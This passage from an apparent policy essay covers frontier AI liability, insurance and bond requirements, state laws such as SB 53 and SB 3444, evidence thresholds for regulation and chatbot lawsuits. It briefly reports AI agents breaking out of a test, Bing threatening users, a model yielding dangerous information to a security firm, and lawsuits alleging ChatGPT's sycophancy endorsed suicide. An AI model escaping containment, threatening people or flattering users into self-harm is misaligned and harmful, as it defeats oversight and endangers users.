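| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million after the first | $3 million after the first |
| Filings on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| Insurance, bond or reserved capital | No | No | No |

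None of the three laws requires a financial guarantee. Their fines punish a developer for failing to report or follow its plan but don't compensate anyone the model hurts, so they aren't a substitute. A $3 million fine is about 0.002 percent of the cash Anthropic had on hand when it applied to sell shares. Individuals can't sue under the Illinois law, according to the Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*, so victims have to rely on ordinary tort law.

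Legislators left out liability after the fight over SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that new bills in California, New York and Michigan all departed from SB 1047's liability provisions, which had been among its most controversial. New York's bill originally required audits, but industry opposition got even that requirement removed, according to the newsletter Transformer, reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026).

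These laws are fairly easy to defend as equal treatment because they address information that only the developers have and cost little compared with the revenue of the companies they cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition went further, saying SB 315 asked only for "the baseline of accountability we already expect from every other high-impact industry", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. In some of those industries, the baseline also includes proof of ability to pay, which SB 315 doesn't require.

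Congress could block some state laws that single out frontier developers. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. General laws would still have applied, so negligence suits could have continued, but the draft might have blocked a state rule imposing strict liability for training a frontier model.

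### The case against special rules

One objection is that the law should regulate how people use AI instead of the models themselves. The same model can write a recipe, review a mortgage application or run a chemical plant, and the danger depends mostly on the use. The House's bipartisan task force on AI took this view in December 2024. Center Forward (2026) gives the example of rules for doctors who use AI to treat patients. Industry groups make a related argument. At the April hearing in Illinois, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association opposed treating AI as a product, partly because its behavior depends on users' prompts.

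Rules about how AI is used are probably best for hospitals and banks, which already have regulators who understand the work. But such rules don't stop criminals who ignore them, or cover accidents that happen before anyone has put the model to use. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, so there was no customer to regulate. Jay Obernolte, who co-chaired the House task force, has since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which puts duties on developers.

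Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers to rely on general liability law. He told CNBC in September that the labs "need to take responsibility for themselves" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). This approach is attractive because it treats everyone the same, but it can work badly when a developer is bankrupt and can't pay for much of the damage. Opponents could answer that companies outside AI also lack assets, so a fair legislature would require financial security from any company that could do more damage than it could pay for. They are right in principle, and such a law would also cover the virus laboratory, but a regulator would have to estimate the worst accident that every business in the country could cause. Congress has never attempted this, and has dealt with reactors, rockets and tankers separately.

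Special rules might also protect the companies they are meant to restrain from smaller competitors. If compliance cost every developer $15 million a year, it would take 0.025 percent of revenue at a company with $60 billion and 25 percent at one with $60 million. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared Anthropic's safety proposals to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generics. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations when Amodei called for compulsory testing in June. Jarrett Catlin of the trade group TechNet said at the Illinois hearing that smaller companies have trouble keeping up with different rules in every state.

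The usual reply is to exempt small companies, and according to Lawfare, Amodei wants fewer hurdles for those that are not working at the frontier. An exemption spares small companies the paperwork, but it also leaves out any that build a dangerous model, like the 20-person firm. For financial security, it is better to charge according to risk, so that a small firm with a harmless model pays almost nothing. A small firm with a very dangerous model might be unable to afford the charge, but that would be hard to call unfair.

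Foreign competition raises a similar problem, because a law that makes an American developer buy insurance but not a Chinese rival treats two equally dangerous models differently. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports that Bessent told Congress the country needs more open-source models of its own to "push back against China". The Oil Pollution Act suggests a partial solution, since it requires foreign tankers, too, to show that they can pay before they use American ports. A state could require the same of anyone who sells access to a frontier model there, wherever the company is based. Some companies might leave, as Catlin warned they could leave Illinois. The requirement would also do little about weights that anyone can download, so an American company that publishes its models would still have a legitimate complaint.

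### Liability shields

If frontier developers aren't different enough to deserve special burdens, they presumably don't deserve special protection either. Illinois considered such protection in 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

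In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. It could write the protocol itself and redact trade secrets. It could skip both documents if it expected no material difference in abilities or risks between the new model and a frontier model it had already evaluated. The nuclear industry also got protection from liability in 1957, but that arrangement included a $560 million fund for victims of a reactor accident, whereas SB 3444 included no fund for victims.

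Suppose a developer carelessly releases an agent that breaks into factory controls on its own and wrecks $900 million of machinery. Under negligence law, the developer owes $900 million. If the damage is $1.1 billion and the developer has published the required documents, it owes nothing under SB 3444. The bill would therefore have given developers a reason to argue in court that they caused more damage. The ARCH Act uses a similar threshold for the opposite purpose, to make developers strictly liable for the largest accidents.

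The bill also favored large companies. It protected only developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing to train. The 20-person firm in the earlier example would have been liable for carelessness that the bill excused in a larger competitor. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*) that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't typically depend on the company's state of mind. The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

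Ball's private certification plan would require more of developers in return for protection from suits over customers' misuse. Government-authorized specialists would certify developers, and Ball wanted them to set standards in advance because courts decide cases slowly and unpredictably. California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that failed this year, used the same idea. An early version would have given certified developers a defense to suits over injuries and property damage.

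Certification could improve safety if the standards were higher than those developers would otherwise meet. But a certified developer has little financial reason to do more. In the earlier Hand test example, negligence law gave the developer a reason to add a $2 million safeguard. If the harm came from customers' misuse and the certifier had overlooked the safeguard, a protected developer would save $2 million by leaving it out. A fairer bargain would treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, or would require certified developers to pay into a fund for victims. Ball joined OpenAI after making the proposal, according to Ziosi.

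### What the labs asked for

Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that the government should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". The labs' own statements are more complicated than that.

OpenAI had come closest to asking for one. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom proposing a "safe harbor" from California's rules for developers who complied with federal or international frameworks. That would have spared developers overlapping regulation, but not lawsuits by injured people. But OpenAI then testified in favor of SB 3444, which Cutinello describes as the company's own initiative. A spokesperson said in April that OpenAI supported the bill's approach because it reduced serious risks while letting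 people and businesses use the technology. In May, after heavy criticism, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for support. This explanation is not very convincing, since the safe harbor was the main benefit the bill offered developers, but OpenAI had clearly disowned the provision four months before Bessent testified.

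Anthropic had opposed SB 3444 from the start, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In his essay of September 12, Amodei wanted the leading labs to agree on safety standards and slow down together, and he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Wright (2026), in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. He meant a waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. People could still have sued Anthropic over harm done by its models. If Bessent was thinking of antitrust liability, he described the request correctly, but his argument that developers are careful because they must pay for what they build doesn't apply to that kind of liability.

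David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, objected to the conditions the labs had attached to a slowdown rather than to a shield against lawsuits. He wrote that if labs demand their "preferred regulatory framework" before slowing down, it "will look like blackmail of the public and the political system". CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports his general position that developers are responsible for safety, which would be hard to reconcile with such a shield.

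An antitrust waiver would still be a special favor. Felstead (2026) thought antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, though OpenAI said in September that it didn't currently believe a waiver was necessary. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of the request, and former commissioner Alvaro Bedoya warned of a cartel. Much depends on what the companies would discuss. Sharing a method for detecting attempts to build a biological weapon helps the public and does little to reduce competition. An agreement to hold back new models for three months might also prevent accidents, but it would let the companies keep charging for their old ones without fear of being overtaken. Amodei wrote that officials would not need to take part in these conversations, but their absence would make an agreement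 to delay models harder to police.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. They include neither relief from liability nor a duty to carry insurance or post a bond.

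## How much proof to demand before acting

Some people who think it fair to single out frontier developers would still wait for more evidence. How much they should want depends on the decision. A court has to establish what happened before ordering a company to compensate a victim, but a legislature that requires every frontier developer to carry insurance is predicting what could happen, and it may have good reason to act on a danger that no plaintiff could prove in court.

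### Proof in court

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Some claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, the standard many states set for punitive damages. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges generally avoid putting a percentage on the two higher standards.

All three standards apply to a single event, which can make it hard to see a risk that is obvious across many events. In the earlier example, a model raised an attack's chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, and the victims recovered nothing. But if criminals attempted 100 such attacks, 15 would succeed instead of 10. None of the 15 victims could prove that the attack on them was one of the extra five, but a legislature would still have good reason to want to prevent those five. A shortage of successful lawsuits is therefore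 poor evidence that a danger is small.

Legislatures face no comparable standard when they make economic rules. Government agencies have less freedom because they can do only what a statute authorizes. Courts have therefore had to decide how much proof of danger a statute requires, most notably in two cases about toxic substances.

### Lead and benzene

In 1970 Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". It was thinking of lead, which refiners had added to gasoline since 1923 to improve engine performance. Lead is poisonous at high concentrations, and cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old paint, so researchers could not isolate the harm from gasoline. In 1973 the EPA still found "a significant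 risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children, and ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of gasoline to 0.5 grams a gallon over five years.

Manufacturers sued, arguing that the EPA needed proof of actual harm from lead in gasoline alone. They first won before three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That ruling, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), required factual proof that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reheard the case and upheld the EPA's rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl* (1976). Judge Skelly Wright wrote in the court's opinion that "endanger means something less than actual harm", just as a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Because the law was meant to prevent harm, the EPA could act before the harm occurred, and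 it could consider lead from gasoline together with lead from other sources. *Precautionary Controls*, a legal commentary from the time, took the close vote as a sign of how hard it is for judges to review rules about the future.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited this kind of precaution in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence of danger at 10 or below. Its policy was to presume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless there was clear proof that it was, and to set the lowest limit that industry could manage. OSHA estimated that companies would have to invest about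 $266 million and spend roughly another $200 million in the first year to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. At refineries that made benzene, the initial cost was about $82,000 for each of 300 workers.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens's main opinion held that OSHA first had to find that benzene posed a significant risk in the workplace. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. OSHA could make cautious assumptions and did not need scientific certainty, but it had to estimate the risk rather than leave industry to prove that there was none. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Court added that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits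 of such a limit exceeded its costs.

Both cases interpret particular statutes, so Congress could require AI insurance without making any finding about risk. The cases would matter if Congress left the decision to an agency, because the statute's wording would then determine how much evidence the agency needed. The science also differs in an important way, because lead and benzene had clearly hurt people at high doses and the agencies had to estimate what lower doses would do. Legislators worried about an AI catastrophe have to reason in the other direction, from small incidents to a disaster that nobody has seen.

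### A threshold for acting

How likely must a danger be to justify a rule? Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Let *B* be the net gain from the rule if it is, and *C* the loss from the rule if it proves needless. The rule does more good than harm on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Solving for *p* gives the threshold

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose an insurance rule costs $3 billion whether or not the danger is real, and prevents $100 billion of losses if it is. Then *C* is $3 billion, *B* is $97 billion, and the rule is worth having if the danger is more than 3 percent likely. A long pause in frontier development might cost $300 billion in delayed benefits and prevent $600 billion of losses. Then *B* and *C* are both $300 billion, and the pause is worth having only if the danger is more than 50 percent likely.

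The same formula helps explain the courtroom standards. In a civil case, wrongly taking $1 million from a defendant seems about as bad as wrongly denying it to a victim, so the threshold is 50 percent. For criminal cases, the English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent.

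| Decision | Loss if wrong to act (*C*) | Net gain if right to act (*B*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance rule | $3 billion | $97 billion | 3% |
| Long pause | $300 billion | $300 billion | 50% |
| Civil judgment | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Criminal conviction, on Blackstone's ratio | 10 | 1 | 91% |

People who disagree sharply about the danger can therefore agree about a measure. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 40 percent should both support this insurance rule and oppose this pause. If the probability is 40 percent, refusing to adopt the insurance rule until harm is more likely than not would mean giving up an average net gain of $37 billion.

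*B* includes only losses that the rule would prevent. If the insurance rule prevented half of the $100 billion, its net gain would be $47 billion and the threshold would double to 6 percent. In the earlier coverage example, a $10 billion policy gave a developer almost no reason to prevent a $2 trillion disaster, so someone defending that policy can't count the whole $2 trillion as its benefit.

### Disputed probabilities

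The formula is of little use if nobody can estimate *p*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that no past data exist to calibrate an estimate of the risk from human-level AI. They also think the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson (2024) replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities.

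Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also thinks experts can do better than guess. They can separately estimate how likely developers are to build AI that exceeds human abilities, how likely it is to pursue the wrong goals, and how likely that is to end in extinction, then multiply the estimates to get the overall risk. Each estimate can draw on past events, such as narrow systems beating people at chess, chatbots threatening their users, or humans driving animals extinct.

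Multiplying estimates is a reasonable way to organize a guess, but it multiplies their errors too. Estimates of 50, 40 and 10 percent give an overall risk of 2 percent. The actual risk is 16 percent if each estimate is half the true value, and 0.25 percent if each is twice the true value. That range spans the 3 percent threshold for the insurance rule but is well below the threshold for the pause.

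Tokson also relied on a survey in which, he wrote, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 percent or more. In a large survey of AI researchers published in 2024, the share who did so was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question. That is still a remarkable level of concern, but these surveys measure opinion, and knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone an expert forecaster.

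Weil (2025) argued in *The case for AI liability* that liability avoids much of this problem because legislators don't have to agree on the size of the risk. Developers pay damages in proportion to the harm their models cause, so they have every reason to estimate their own risk well. In the formula, liability has a low *C* because most of its cost arises only if the danger is real. But it still works poorly for harms that a developer could not pay for. An insurance requirement helps with this, but it costs money in advance.

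### Waiting to learn

The formula also compares acting now with never acting, when a legislature could wait a year and decide then. Suppose the danger that would justify the long pause is 60 percent likely, and a year of research would settle whether it is real. Pausing now has an expected value of

60% × $300 billion − 40% × $300 billion = $60 billion.

If the danger is real, waiting a year might let $30 billion of harm happen that an immediate pause would have prevented. Waiting, and then pausing only if necessary, would be worth

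60% × $270 billion = $162 billion.

So it is better to wait, even though 60 percent is above the original 50 percent threshold. If *D* is the loss from delay when the danger is real, acting at once is better only when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *D*), which here is 91 percent. But if the whole disaster could happen during that year, *D* is $300 billion and the threshold returns to 50 percent.

A legislature has much less reason to wait when it can reverse a measure. If the insurance rule's $3 billion cost is spread evenly over ten years, and research shows after one year that the rule is needless, the legislature can repeal it having wasted only $0.3 billion. If a year without the rule would cost $9.7 billion when the danger is real, the threshold for acting at once is $0.3 billion divided by $10 billion, the sum of the two losses, or 3 percent again. Repeal is politically harder than this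 calculation assumes, as the repeated extensions of the federal promise to rocket companies show.

Some decisions by developers are harder to reverse than laws. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back, so a year's delay in regulating such releases could do permanent damage. Waiting is also valuable only if somebody does the research in the meantime, and legislators may learn nothing in a year when developers keep their test results secret.

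### The precautionary principle

Many people who want to act early appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The weak version holds that a lack of certainty about serious harm is no reason to postpone measures that are worth their cost. The Rio Declaration, which more than 170 governments adopted in 1992, applies roughly this version to environmental damage. Few people would reject the weak version, but it doesn't indicate which measures are worth their cost.

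Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm, and make those who want to go ahead prove that it is safe. A Hawaii AI bill explicitly adopted one. As quoted in Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, the bill would have required regulation of substantial possible risks "even if the supporting evidence is speculative".

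The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Releasing a model might lead to a devastating cyberattack, while banning it might leave people to die of a disease it would have helped cure. Both are substantial possible risks, and the evidence for both may be speculative, so a government that consistently followed Hawaii's principle could neither allow the model nor ban it. In practice, people who invoke the principle avoid this paralysis by considering only some of the risks. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which Reason quotes at length, that when experiments become more expensive, people try fewer of them and continue to suffer from hazards that a successful experiment would have reduced.

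Tokson defends maximin, a narrower rule for catastrophes, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The outcomes in the pause example are as follows.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −$300 billion | −$300 billion | −$300 billion |
| No pause | −$600 billion | $0 | −$600 billion |

Under maximin, the right choice is to pause, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. Tokson avoids that result by applying the rule only to "nontrivial" risks, but deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough estimate of their probability. The table also leaves out the possibility that pausing could lead to catastrophe. Somebody who fears that a less careful country would take the lead during a pause would fill in the first row differently, and the right choice under maximin might then be to carry on.

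A refundable burden, such as the assurance bond described earlier, partly avoids Sunstein's objection because the activity can continue while evidence accumulates.

But even if the state held the $10 billion bond in the earlier example for five years and then returned all of it, the developer would still lose $3 billion in forgone earnings. For a company that couldn't raise the money, the bond would amount to a ban. If the state refused to return the bond until the developer proved that no harm would ever happen, it would in effect be applying the strong principle. A bond therefore has to pass the same test as any other measure, although the refund makes its *C* much smaller than that of a ban.

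### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of models more powerful than any then available to the public, to prevent harms of $500 million or more. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

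Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, would have demanded even more proof. As quoted in the institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, he wanted rules that treat new algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and rely on "actual evidence of harm". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates* likewise put the burden of proof on those who want regulation. It said they should first demonstrate a systemic problem, then define the outcome they want, identify ways to achieve it, and rank these by cost-effectiveness or risk. The article argued that most proposals failed at the first step.

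Criminal law is a poor analogy for most of the measures in dispute. Courts demand so much proof of guilt because imprisoning an innocent person is a terrible wrong. Making a company buy insurance it turns out not to need is a much smaller one, so requiring insurance should take less proof. Thierer's presumption makes more sense for bans and long pauses.

"Actual evidence of harm" is also ambiguous. Thierer's standard could allow early action if such evidence includes tests showing that a model can help someone build a biological weapon. But if people must already have been hurt, no rule could prevent the first catastrophe. That may be acceptable where the first accident is likely to be small, since ordinary liability can deal with it and everyone can learn from it, but it is much less acceptable where the first accident could be an epidemic.

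Dean Ball asked for less proof. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he called SB 1047 premature and wanted to wait until someone had more clearly demonstrated the potential for catastrophe, though he didn't insist on deaths. He thought better evidence would lead to a more precise bill, probably from Congress, which he considered better placed than California to regulate frontier AI. He also worried about setting a precedent for regulating other new technologies based on speculation.

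Ball argued that people who thought it dangerous to wait had to believe three things:

- Models would jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody would control those models properly, because a developer published the weights, failed to monitor its users, or was itself malicious.
- Governments would remain indifferent while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

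He found the first belief the most plausible. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill, so a small improvement in a model's hacking ability could make a large difference. He doubted the second because companies such as OpenAI were watching for misuse, and because he expected companies that published weights to test them first. He thought the third was wrong. The US government had taken extraordinary control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic, and could seize an AI company's computers under the Defense Production Act if it felt threatened.

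If each of the three beliefs independently had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5 percent. That is a good argument against the long pause. But 12.5 percent is more than four times the threshold for the insurance rule, so that cheaper measure could still be worthwhile even if Ball is right that the combination is unlikely. How strongly his argument counted against SB 1047 depends on what the bill would have cost, which the two sides also disputed.

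Events have partly supported Ball's view of government. California, New York and Illinois have since passed the laws described earlier. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that through June 2026 the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had become law. So governments did act, but mainly on reporting requirements, and Congress has yet to pass the FRONTIER Act. Ball's own 2025 proposals didn't depend on a catastrophe happening first.

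His second belief was that a company was unlikely to publish a model with catastrophic abilities, but the security firm Mindgard has since obtained dangerous information from an open-weight Chinese model, as an earlier section described. This suggests that American companies' caution is not enough to keep dangerous abilities under control, though it does not establish that the Chinese model could cause a catastrophe.

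### How demands for evidence can delay it

Legislators who refuse to require disclosure until they have evidence of harm may never get that evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence often fails to emerge on its own because the companies a rule would affect control much of the relevant information. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Fear of lawsuits, as noted earlier, can also discourage companies from investigating dangers or disclosing them.

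Researchers also study some harms more than others. It is relatively easy to test whether a chatbot insults a particular group, and much harder to measure how millions of conversations affect society. A legislature that acted only on existing studies would tend to neglect the harms that are hard to measure, even if they were worse.

Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone what they call substantive rules, which restrict what developers may do with their systems. Process rules, which govern how developers do their work, are different because they usually cost less and produce information. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. The article lists 15 process measures for AI, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers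 and prompt reports of serious incidents. It also proposes letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make careless companies easier to identify. By its count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

One worry is that reporting rules are the first step toward heavier ones. Casper and colleagues reply that heavier rules would follow only if the information persuaded people they were necessary. This is a good answer to anyone who sincerely wants policy to follow the evidence, but it is less reassuring to a developer who expects the press and plaintiffs' lawyers to exaggerate every report.

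The article also compares some opponents of AI regulation with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research as a way to delay action. It notes that a well-known appeal for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Those affiliations are a reason to examine the authors' claims closely, but they don't make the claims false. The disagreement is narrower than the comparison implies, because the appeal also called for a registry, outside testing and incident reports. It was less clear about whether the law should require them, and it reserved its high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies.

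When there is little evidence, the case for requiring financial security is weaker than the case for requiring disclosure but stronger than the case for a ban. An insurance requirement doesn't restrict what a model may do, and a good insurer would gather information about the risk. But the premium in the earlier coverage example, $110 million a year, is far more than the cost of filing a report.

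### Rules that take effect when evidence arrives

A legislature can also pass a rule now that applies only if specified evidence appears later. Legislators who think the danger is remote can vote for it expecting it never to apply, and if the evidence does appear, nobody has to wait for a new bill. The difficulty is choosing evidence that would appear early enough and be hard to dispute.

Anthropic has proposed a rule of this kind. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).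 The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic's June policy framework had named a fourth category of catastrophic risk, AI that automates its own research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the department of an imminent risk, though the developer could choose and pay those evaluators.

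Critics thought this demanded too much proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In the formula's terms, the draft explicitly required judges to weigh *C* but not *B*, although the department's petition would presumably describe the danger in detail.

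Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the basic approach. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse, but not one so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He said that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said that the draft left developers' liability intact, and he promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

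Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should take a dangerous model down first and debate it afterwards. He said the government had already done this with Anthropic's Fable 5, but had improvised and damaged relations with allies. That episode supports Ball's prediction that Washington would act forcefully when it felt threatened. It also suggests that waiting for an emergency can make the response worse.

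The formula supports a compromise between Cimino and Mowshowitz. Suppose blocking a model for 30 days would cost $1 billion, and would bring a net gain of $49 billion if the danger was real. The block is worthwhile if the danger is more than 2 percent likely. If judges read "foreseeable, imminent risk" as requiring a danger that is more likely than not, they would refuse the block even at 20 percent, when it would bring an average net gain of $9 billion. Keeping the model off the market for years would cost much more and should require more proof. A court could therefore grant a short order on limited evidence and hold a full hearing before extending it. As Mowshowitz noted, the workplace safety law that Cimino cited as a model already lets the Labor Department obtain a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer.

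Insurance and bonds need an earlier trigger, because no insurer would sell affordable cover for an attack that experts expected next week, and a developer might be unable to raise money for a bond during an emergency. The dangerous test result suggested earlier would be a better trigger, and the developer would have to provide the security before releasing the model. But a developer could avoid the requirement by skipping the test or running an easy version. To prevent that, the law could require the same security for any frontier model that had not passed a test set by someone other than its developer.

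## What evidence of harm exists now

A rule that takes effect when evidence arrives depends on what counts as evidence. People who argue about the harm AI has done may have any of these in mind:

- Lawsuits over individual deaths can establish that a product killed someone, but only after a court has tested the claims.
- Realized damage shows what AI systems have already cost.
- Near misses show how systems fail outside the laboratory.
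- Controlled tests show what a model can do under known conditions, but not how often anyone will use it that way.
- Forecasts show what informed people expect.

### Deaths and violence linked to chatbots

Much of the public evidence about deaths comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint sets out what the plaintiff hopes to prove, so its claims are allegations, not court findings.

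In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Seven more suits followed in November. Only four of the seven are about deaths, of people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In the other three, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed their own mental health. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless lists all seven as wrongful death litigation.

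A San Francisco court decided in February 2026 to handle twelve product liability cases against OpenAI together. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They also say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without properly testing the effects of its "sycophantic design" (its tendency to agree with users).

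In its answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the boy had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could treat those warnings as evidence of care, or could ask why ChatGPT continued the conversation after detecting the danger so often. AI companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from suits over what other people post. That defense fits chatbots less well than social networks, because a chatbot generates its own replies.

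Other suits concern violence. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A case in state court concerns her death, and a case his estate filed in federal court concerns his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case until the state case ended (Daily Journal, 2026). That same month, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan an attack on her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

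More lawsuits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Law360) reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14. Their complaints share a legal team and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones.

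The rulings in *Garcia*, the Soelberg case and the stalking case decided preliminary questions, and none found that a chatbot had caused a death. The *Garcia* settlement doesn't establish causation either, because companies sometimes pay to avoid a trial they expect to win.

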